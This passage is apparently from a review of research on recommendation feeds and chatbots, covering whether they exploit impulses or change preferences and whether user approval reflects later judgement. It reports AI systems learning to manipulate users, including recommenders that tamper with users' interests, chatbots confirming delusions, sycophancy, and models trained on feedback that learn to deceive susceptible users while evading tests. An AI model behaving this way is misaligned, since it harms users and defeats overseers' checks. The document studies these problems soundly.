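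The evidence of such a loss from phones is weak. People with the limit tool were somewhat more likely to say that their phones made their lives better. Their well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The temporary incentive raised it by 0.09, which is only suggestive after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Researchers could test for this loss directly by having people cut down on phone use for a month and comparing how much they enjoy an ordinary evening before and after. If their evenings improved, they would have a reason to use their phones less that they could accept even late at night.

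## Do recommendation feeds serve impulses or change what users want?

Critics of recommendation feeds often conflate two claims. The first is that feeds exploit momentary impulses, so people watch more than they want to. The second is that feeds change what people want. If only the first is true, the news reader still wants council reports in December, and an app that made it easier to find them and to stop reading would help her. If the second is true, she may use the same app to find more stories about feuds.

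The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives fairly good evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't explain why companies that measure their users closely would keep serving impulses that users regret. Greed is one possible reason, but a company could make the same mistake while trying its best to please people.

### Browsing on impulse

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the chips out of reach.

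In their model, each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one. Each item tempts the impulsive system with probability p, and the user then goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether she stays. It gains v on average from each item until it stops benefiting, and after each item there is a probability q that it will still benefit from the next. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

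A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the items still benefit her. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. In the second, she has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to tempt her. This part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts gives:

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

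If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the first part averages five items and is worth 5 in total, whatever p is.

| Chance that an item tempts her (p) | Average items per session | Items after she has had enough | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because the reflective system also decides whether to open the app at all. Once she expects to lose more in the second part than she gains in the first, she is better off quitting. If a company kept making its items more tempting, her sessions would grow from five items to ten and then stop. As long as she gains anything from a session, the company can lengthen it by raising p, so she gains nothing from her longest sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their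 accounts.

Session lengths can't show the company in time that it is making the user worse off. Starting from p = 0.5, the company could lengthen the average session from six items to nine by raising p to 0.8, which would cut the user's net value from 4 to 1. It could also reach nine by keeping items interesting for longer, with q at 0.875, which would raise her net value to 7.

More tempting items can also be better. Suppose v rises with temptation, so that v = 2 + p. The user then does best when p is about 0.55, with sessions of about six items and a net value of 6.5. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.9, at more than 14 items, but her net value is then zero. Longer sessions therefore accompany higher net value only until p reaches about 0.55, after which they accompany lower net value. Features such as autoplay can likewise help or harm the user, depending on what plays next.

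Whether she endorses a session also depends on what she compares it with. At p = 0.8, a session is worth 1 more to her than not opening the app, so she can reasonably open it. But it is worth 4 less than a session that ends when she has had enough. Asking her in a survey only whether she is glad to have the app would miss that loss.

The model leaves out any change in her tastes, which are the same after the ninth item as before the first and would be the same after a year. It also counts the reflective system's preferences as her real ones, which is an assumption about which system's judgement matters. It describes the version of the reader's story in which her choices late on Sunday differ from those she would make on Monday morning.

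### What it takes to steer a feed

A user who knows she has this problem could try to train the feed by ignoring what tempts her. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much patience that takes. In the model, a user's reflective system determines whether she opens an item, and her impulsive system determines how long she stays. The algorithm maximises the time users spend and infers what kind of user each person is from what she opens.

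Suppose the news reader gets 4 points from a feud and 5 from a council report, but spends ten minutes on a feud and only four on a report. If she opens everything, the app gets the most time from her by showing her feuds. To change that, she must open fewer than 40% of the feuds it offers, so that each feud offered brings in less than four minutes on average.

Refusing a feud costs her 4 points now, while each report she later gets in place of a feud gains her only 1 point. When the other users like feuds enough for the app to show them by default, Shirali shows that she will refuse only if the number of items she plans for, including the current one, is more than

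r(report) / (r(report) − r(feud)),

where r is the value of each item to her. Here that is 5/(5 − 4), or five items. If a feud were worth 4.5 points, she would have to plan for more than ten. So steering takes most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one she prefers. A user who plans less far ahead opens every feud, and the algorithm has no reason to stop offering them.

Giving her another way to show that she isn't interested makes this easier. If she lost 0.1 points by pressing a small button, the threshold would fall from five items to 3.5, because she could press it and still open some of the feuds. But the model assumes that the algorithm already accounts for users' strategies. A real system has to learn what a refusal means, so steering it probably takes longer.

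The reader could also tell the system what she wants. In the main test in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. Participants who filled in a structured form instead were almost evenly split, preferring the feed built from the form 33% of the time and the baseline 28%. But neither an interview nor a button would help the reader if the feed had already changed her wishes.

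### How a feed could change what people want

A feed's record of a reader's choices depends partly on what the feed showed her. Suppose the app shows her eight stories about feuds and two council reports, and she opens half of each. The log then contains four feud stories and one report. A system that counted clicks without adjusting for what it had shown her would register a strong preference for feuds and show her even more of them. Her feed would narrow even though her tastes had not changed.

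In a second feedback loop, reading about feuds may make the reader like them more, so she opens a larger share of the feud stories she sees. Both loops add more and more feuds to the log. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, describe this circularity as a severe problem for research, because preferences shape what people watch, which can in turn shape their preferences.

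Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, ask whether a system could learn to use the second loop to raise its score. They call this "user tampering". User tampering is learnable if the system can affect a user's hidden interests and would get more engagement by doing so. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have taught it to make if its recommendations didn't affect users' later interests.

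They tested this with simulated users who were shown 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The researchers programmed users to become more attached to their own side when they saw articles from the other side. They then trained a recommender to maximise clicks with Q-learning, one of the methods Krueger and colleagues had tested.

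With left-wing users, the trained system first tried mainly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. Around the second quarter of the session it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. It then showed mostly left-wing articles until the end. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to a centrist, whose interests it couldn't shift.

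Showing the strong left user some right-wing articles could increase her total clicks. If her interests never changed, 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. But if eight right-wing articles were enough to raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing one to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed, then seven left-wing articles, followed by eight right-wing ones and 15 more left-wing ones, would get about 15 clicks.

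Yet a crude policy earned about as much reward in the simulation by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept leading to tampering despite this safer alternative. The result also suggests that designers might sometimes be able to prevent tampering with little loss of reward.

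The simulation can't show that real feeds polarise people, because the researchers built the polarising effect into it. Krueger and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite in their simulated recommender, where people came to like whatever they saw. In both simulations, systems trained with ordinary methods learned to influence users in the way the simulation allowed. This is good evidence that a system can learn to exploit a weakness in its users without anyone intending it. Experiments with people are needed to show whether they have that weakness and how strong it is.

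### Short exposure on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues ran four such experiments with 8,883 people in total. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants saw a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the four were evenly split.

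The slanted recommendations led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose liberal videos 12 points less often. If people had picked at random, both shares would have shifted by about 12 points, so the liberals partly resisted the recommendations.

Political opinions, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly moved. The three experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, but most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were two small conservative shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05, both in one experiment on the minimum wage. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos, and a series that grew more extreme had no more effect than one that didn't. Moderates' opinions did respond to whether their assigned videos were liberal or conservative, so the measure could detect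 persuasion.

These results are evidence against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. They are much weaker evidence about slow change, because participants watched for only about 23 minutes, which is very short for acquiring a taste. That is still long for a persuasion experiment; Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable studies in one journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds.

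Suppose each weekly session shifted a viewer's opinion by 0.01, too little for these experiments to detect. If every shift lasted and added to the one before, her opinion would move by 0.52 in a year, more than half the scale. But the effect of one session might fade before the next, or her opinion might shift a little and then stop changing. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, so they don't rule out slow change, but anyone who believes it happens still needs evidence from longer studies.

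### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Some of that evidence comes from a seven-week experiment on X in the summer of 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Some of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the study could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

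The table gives the effects in standard deviations, relative to people who stayed on the feed they already had. For the first two political outcomes, a positive number means a more conservative view.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| All views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
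| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and hostility, but switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. The comparison for switching off included about three times as many people, so it would probably have detected a reversal as large as the original shift in political views.

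The accounts people followed help explain why there was no reversal. The algorithm showed posts from political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, the share of its posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than if they had never left it. Gauthier and colleagues think this could also be why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from switching off the platforms' algorithms.

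A lasting effect doesn't prove a lasting change of taste. Someone's views may stay where they are because she now prefers activists' posts, or because she followed 20 activists in July and never got round to unfollowing them. Similarly, if the news reader had followed new sources since January, a button that restored her January ranking wouldn't bring back the January mix unless it also restored the list of sources she followed then.

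The study also doesn't follow the same people through both changes. Those who switched off the algorithmic feed had chosen it before the experiment or had never changed the default, and they may differ from people who had sought out the chronological one. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but they accept that they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. The political shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, and it reflects what one platform promoted in one summer.

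### Six months of altered feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, tested feeds designed to produce effects that researchers hoped for. It used a browser extension to alter what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved thoughtful posts up and toxic ones down, and another added news from sources across the political spectrum.

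Taken together, the five new feeds reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points. The effect is small, and hostility was one of ten main outcomes, so chance is a greater concern than if it had been the only outcome tested. But the estimated effect was in the same direction for all five feeds, and earlier experiments had found effects of similar size. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

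The same feeds slightly lowered users' ratings of their previous two weeks on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. As the two-system model predicts, people can evidently spend longer on a platform without reporting a better experience, although these averages combine five different feeds.

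The feed with added news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations and lowered the experience ratings by 0.068. People may dislike the steps but would approve of the result, like the violin pupil, or they may dislike both. The feed that promoted thoughtful posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by almost as much without a significant fall in the ratings, so reducing hostility probably did not require a less pleasant feed.

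The added news also casts doubt on the tampering simulation's assumption that seeing news from the other side makes users more attached to their own. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people who subscribed to such news became slightly less hostile toward the other side.

Six months is a much better test of slow change than 23 minutes, and the effects were still small. They might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who post would adapt to it. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Nearly 17,000 people answered the first survey and only 3,739 answered the last, although the researchers found no sign that this dropout biased the comparison.

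### The question the experiments leave out

All three sets of experiments measured mainly political attitudes rather than tastes. Someone can change her mind about Ukraine and still want the same mix of news, or come to love political feuds without changing her opinions. The closest measure of changed tastes is whom people followed on X, but even that could reflect what the algorithm showed them.

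None of the three papers reports whether people endorsed the way they had changed. A user who became more hostile to Ukraine's president might say she had been naive and was now better informed. One who felt cooler towards her own party might be pleased to be less partisan, or might feel that someone had weakened a loyalty she valued. An average shift of 0.12 standard deviations is compatible with any of these reactions.

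Asking people directly would be difficult, because they can't see what the feed did to them. On X, 25.2% of users who switched the algorithm on thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the algorithm moved people in only one direction, about one in 18 of those who switched it on held that view because of it. Those users couldn't tell that the algorithm was the reason, since they would remember only reading posts and making up their own minds.

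Researchers could avoid this problem by describing the group result. Before the experiment, they could ask people whether they would choose a feed that tended to shift its users' views or tastes in a particular way. Afterwards, they could show the same people what had happened on average and ask again. This would show whether people endorsed the feed's influence beforehand, and whether using the feed had changed their answer.

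## Do people approve chatbot conversations that they later regret?

People usually can't tell when their feed has shifted their politics, so researchers can't ask them whether they mind. Conversations with chatbots can leave better evidence, because people describe their plans, ask what they should do, and sometimes come back to the same conversation to say how it went. They can also rate the conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

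*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of such records. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### What counts as a distorting conversation

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. A chatbot might lead her to think the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might get the facts right but press her into ranking economic needs above nature, which isn't her real view. Or she might know what she thinks but, because she is short of time, submit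 a public comment written by the chatbot that doesn't express her view.

By values they mean lasting principles that guide someone across many situations. They don't count deferring to someone else as disempowerment in itself.

Researchers can rarely tell what a person's values are from a transcript, so they mostly measured a conversation's potential to distort the person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model filtered out conversations with almost no such potential, such as technical work, and a more capable one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential for distorted beliefs is severe if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion. For value judgements, it is severe if the user systematically hands moral questions to the chatbot.

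Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Anthropic's own summary of the study gives rates of roughly 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate cases were more common, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

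Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. For beliefs, these included a user adopting a false idea and acting on it, such as by ending a relationship. For value judgements and actions, they included expressions of regret. The researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found no signs of distorted value judgements, but they point out that people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

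Conversations that could distort beliefs tended to escalate. Typically, a user brought up a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, worries about a few coincidences could grow into a belief in coordinated surveillance. Each confirmation made the next claim easier to accept, much as each of Gandhi's pills made him more willing to take another. Conversations about value judgements and actions escalated less often, and users in them mostly kept returning with the same kind of request.

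### Ratings with and without regret

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the share across all rated conversations, which is the baseline in this table:

| Type of distortion | Ratings where there was moderate or severe potential | Ratings where there were signs that it had happened |
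| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Above the baseline | Above the baseline |
| Value judgements | Above the baseline | Well below the baseline |
| Actions | Above the baseline | Well below the baseline |

Users whose actions didn't fit their values had often sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had written or coached them to write. Summaries of these conversations include remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". Some users had come back after seeing the effect of the message. Their ratings may therefore resemble delayed elicitation, except that nobody prompted them to reconsider.

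Users with distorted beliefs had also acted on what Claude told them, sometimes losing money or relationships. But most of them still believed what Claude had said, and they rated the conversations well. A person's evaluative state includes her beliefs, so the conversations had changed the standard by which these users judged them. In this way the users resemble Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she no longer minded eating badly.

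Regret can reveal a harm only if the person still sees it as a harm, or has come to see it that way again. Someone who has come to accept the result won't report regret, so a survey about regret will count the case as a success.

When a chatbot distorts someone's beliefs, other people can also find the harm by checking the facts, such as whether the neighbours really are spying. Value judgements are harder to check. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner's behaviour is acceptable, adopts its harsh verdict, leaves him, and is content with her decision. Even if she would have been more forgiving without Claude, the transcript would contain no sign that she had judged by anyone's values but her own. This could help explain why the researchers found no distorted value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations.

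The method itself accounts for part of the contrast in the table. The researchers treated regret as a sign of distorted actions and value judgements, and people who regret taking advice will naturally rate it badly. They also treated users' thanks to Claude for opening their eyes as a sign that those users had adopted a false belief, and grateful people give good ratings.

For the same reason, the low ratings don't show how often people regret acting on a chatbot's advice. Suppose 1,000 people each send a message that Claude wrote, and 900 are happy with it, 90 regret it silently and 10 return to complain. Only those 10 leave evidence of regret in the transcripts, which would look the same if 500 people instead of 90 had regretted it silently.

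### Other explanations for the high ratings

The high ratings for conversations with mere potential don't depend on signs of regret or gratitude, which makes them more informative about what users like in the moment. They are still hard to interpret, partly because people tend to rate unusually good or bad conversations, so the sample isn't typical. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone in distress may be grateful for almost any kind answer. The pattern held across all the topics Sharma and colleagues examined, but users within a topic could still differ.

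The classifiers also make mistakes. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade. That standard is loose for a four-level scale. It counts a moderate case graded as mild as agreement, although the ratings analysis puts mild and moderate cases in different groups. And because the researchers saw only single conversations, they couldn't tell whether a user who enjoyed one regretted it months later.

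Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may simply have a robust desire to defer. One of their invented test conversations makes this plausible. At one in the afternoon, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten, can't think straight, and asks the assistant to decide what to do. One reply tells the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers class the first reply as supporting disempowerment, yet many tired people would be glad of it both at the time and that evening. Claude's constitution permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so by that standard the first reply might well be the better one.

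This means that a high rating for a "disempowering" conversation isn't always the user's mistake, though it doesn't excuse the conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's delusions. To tell which ratings were mistakes, researchers would have to record what users wanted before the conversation and ask the same people about it later.

### What happens when approval becomes a training signal

Thumbs-up ratings do more harm if a company trains its next model to earn more of them. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and use its scores as a reward when training the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

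Researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then took progressively larger groups of these replies and picked the one that the preference model scored highest in each group. The share of disempowering replies among those picked hardly changed as the groups grew, although it should have risen if the preference model favoured such replies and fallen if it penalised them.

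So the preference model didn't seem to favor such replies, as users' ratings suggest users do, but it didn't correct for that preference either. The result is uncertain because the grader was noisy. It sometimes classed two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update, which gave users' ratings more influence, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

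The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Three days after the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

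OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Its own staff had similarly judged several changes beneficial one at a time, then rejected the model that combined them.

The episode shows that favourable ratings from a short trial can be a poor guide to whether a company will stand by a model a few days later. It doesn't show that the same users first approved of the model and later regretted using it, because OpenAI hasn't published ratings that follow individuals, and those who disliked the update may not have been in the trial. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns even when users' ratings are good.

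In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied a more extreme version of the problem. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful replies, and the models learned to win approval in harmful ways. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise them and treat them badly while behaving well with everyone else.

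A company watching average ratings could easily miss this. If 98 of every 100 users rate a model as they did before and the other two rate it higher, the average improves, even though the model may be harming those two. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests often missed the problem too, and that the remedies they tried helped only partly and sometimes made the behaviour subtler. They programmed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training can exploit if some real people do the same, but not how many would.

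### Choices made after a few minutes

Experiments can compare chatbots that differ in a known way, which Sharma and colleagues could not do with their records. The simplest experiments measure only momentary approval. In the last of five studies reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance.

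Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to cite useful advice as a reason. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Earlier in the project, a different group of 228 people rated emotional support from someone close to them as much more important than emotional support from an AI. What people say they want from a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to which one they will pick after trying it.

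Each conversation had only three turns, and nobody later asked participants whether they stood by their choice. Some may have had good reason for it. For example, someone who wants to feel understood before a difficult phone call may not need an argument first.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four assistants by giving one language model different instructions. The "objective" one put accuracy before agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the ordinary one had no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each assistant to accept a wrong answer. By the end, the objective assistant still gave the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

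Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the assistants. On a five-point scale, participants' average satisfaction was 3.76 with the objective assistant, which was the most accurate, and 4.41 with the ordinary one. They also found the objective assistant less respectful and less trustworthy. Neither sycophantic assistant's ratings differed significantly from the ordinary one's, even though one of the two usually gave way to a wrong answer.

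But participants discussed questions of opinion, so they never saw those wrong answers. The experiment therefore can't show that anyone would prefer a false answer. It also can't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. A warmer assistant with the same commitment to accuracy might have done just as well as the others.

People became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. The overall comparison of the four assistants narrowly missed significance after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. Losing some confidence about a contested question can be unpleasant, but a person may later be glad of it, as with the violin pupil's practice. This loss of confidence would lower the assistant's ratings if people gave them straight after the discussion.

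In a second experiment, 198 other people used the assistants to get feedback on emails they had written. Those with the objective assistant added about eight more words to their drafts than those with the mildly sycophantic one, but the finished emails were no better. So a more critical assistant may make little difference to the result in some ordinary tasks.

### Approval over several weeks

Longer trials can show whether people's approval lasts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions behaved more like a friend, with humour, simulated emotion and interest in the user, while others were more formal and distant.

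After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the friendly versions and half from people warming to the distant ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences commonly used in training overestimate how much people will approve of friendliness in the long run.

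Meanwhile, people with the friendly versions became more attached. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this increased over the month, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. This resembles Berridge and Robinson's distinction between wanting a drug and liking it. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health.

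But the friendly versions were still slightly more engaging at the end, so people's approval had weakened but not turned into rejection. Participants gave a stepwise rating after every conversation, so the falling scores don't show what they thought of the month as a whole. Someone who felt sad to lose the chatbot might have said that the month was worthwhile.

Ibrahim and colleagues found more lasting approval in a three-week trial. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend. People with the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the other assistants did. They also felt increasingly understood by it, although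 it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The assistant that always took people's side may have made them less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Over the three weeks, its users rated their satisfaction with these interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral assistant. They spent no less time with others, but their friends and relatives may have seemed less understanding than the assistant, and the statistical analysis fits this explanation. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to someone close to them.

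The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers planned the measure as exploratory. They also chose topics on which agreement was likely to do harm, so the effect might be smaller in everyday use. If the effect is real, users would struggle to detect it. Someone who finds an evening with her sister slightly disappointing has no reason to blame a chatbot that made her feel better earlier that week. She could keep approving of every conversation without learning that they were making time with her sister less satisfying, an effect she might reject if she knew about it.

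The two trials had different results on whether approval fades. Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly the chatbot was, while Ibrahim and colleagues varied how readily it agreed with people. People may tire of a chatbot's friendliness more easily than of its agreement. The first trial also had more sessions, so the sycophantic assistant might have lost some of its appeal with longer use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but did not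 focus on approval.

In a month-long study, Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had scored on these measures at the start. But participants chose how long to use it, and those whose month was going badly may have used it more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

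The trial measured changes in people's condition over time, but not whether they would approve of those changes. A widower who scores high on dependence may consider the chatbot the best part of his day and not want to give it up, while another person with the same score may be ashamed of depending on it.

Researchers seldom ask about regret directly in trials. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared chatbots that personalised their replies, using either a survey or a memory of the user, with one that didn't. Over repeated sessions, people came to see all the chatbots as more competent. Neither kind of personalisation significantly changed how much people regretted what they had shared or decided during the study. This is mildly reassuring, but if personalised replies had also changed what people thought it reasonable to share, a question about regret could have missed the effect.

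People's immediate approval of a conversation can also match their later judgement. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a relationship that has ended. After one session, users' willingness to recommend it averaged 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8 among people who had only filled in surveys in an app. About 62% of the chatbot's users reported a sudden insight during the session, against 19% of the others. Among those who answered again a week later, the figures were 56% and 23%, and the reduction in distress had also lasted. A week is too short to find out whether an insight about a former partner was true, but these users had had time to think it over without the chatbot.

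## Whose judgement counts after preferences have changed?

Checking facts can expose the false beliefs that some Claude users adopted, but it can't settle a disagreement about values. By December, the news reader may know exactly how she came to love political feuds and still be glad she did, although in January she would have rejected the change after thinking just as carefully.

Philosophers discussed such cases long before recommendation feeds existed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and tells her to think of him as gone if he loses his ideals. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks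 she could reasonably feel bound by her promise, because the young man who could release her no longer seems to exist.

Parfit also imagines someone who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet and now has no such wish. Few people would tell him to start writing poems for the sake of his younger self. The nobleman's early wishes seem to have more authority, but that may be because the peasants need the land. The nobleman's case is therefore weaker evidence about whose judgement should settle what is good for the person who changes.

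Parfit's distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that are not helps here. Someone who plans an evening swim usually wants it only if she still feels like swimming when evening comes. The young poet, however, wanted to write later in life even if he no longer wanted to by then. The January reader's taste in breakfast reading is probably conditional, but her wish not to become someone who reads mainly about feuds is not. An app could ask her in January which of her wishes it should still follow if she changes her mind.

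### Judging a life while leading it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses a woman considering marriage who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. Bykvist argues that what she should do for her own sake depends on how she feels about a life while she is leading it, and not on how she would have felt about a life she never leads.

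Suppose that as a wife she would rate married life at 4 and single life at 7, and as a single woman she would rate single life at 5 and married life at 8. On Bykvist's view we compare only the 4 and the 5, so she should stay single, even though she will then envy her married friends.

Von Weizsäcker makes the same comparison when he ranks options by how content people are once they have adapted. This comparison gives a definite answer, but it relies on the judgement of whichever person the choice produces. Carroll and colleagues point out that we may have no reason to trust that person if someone exerted undue influence to produce them, as Alice's assistant did.

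Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that two natural ideas about well-being may conflict when a person's preferences and desires can both change. The first is that her preferences determine what is better for her, and the second is that her desires determine what is good for her. Imagine someone who dislikes the city when she lives there but would dislike the country even more. When she lives in the country, she likes it but would like the city more. She prefers the city wherever she lives, so it seems better for her. But she dislikes life in the city when she lives there and likes life in the country when she lives there, so we would have to say that something bad for her is better for her than something good.

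### Weighing the selves against one another

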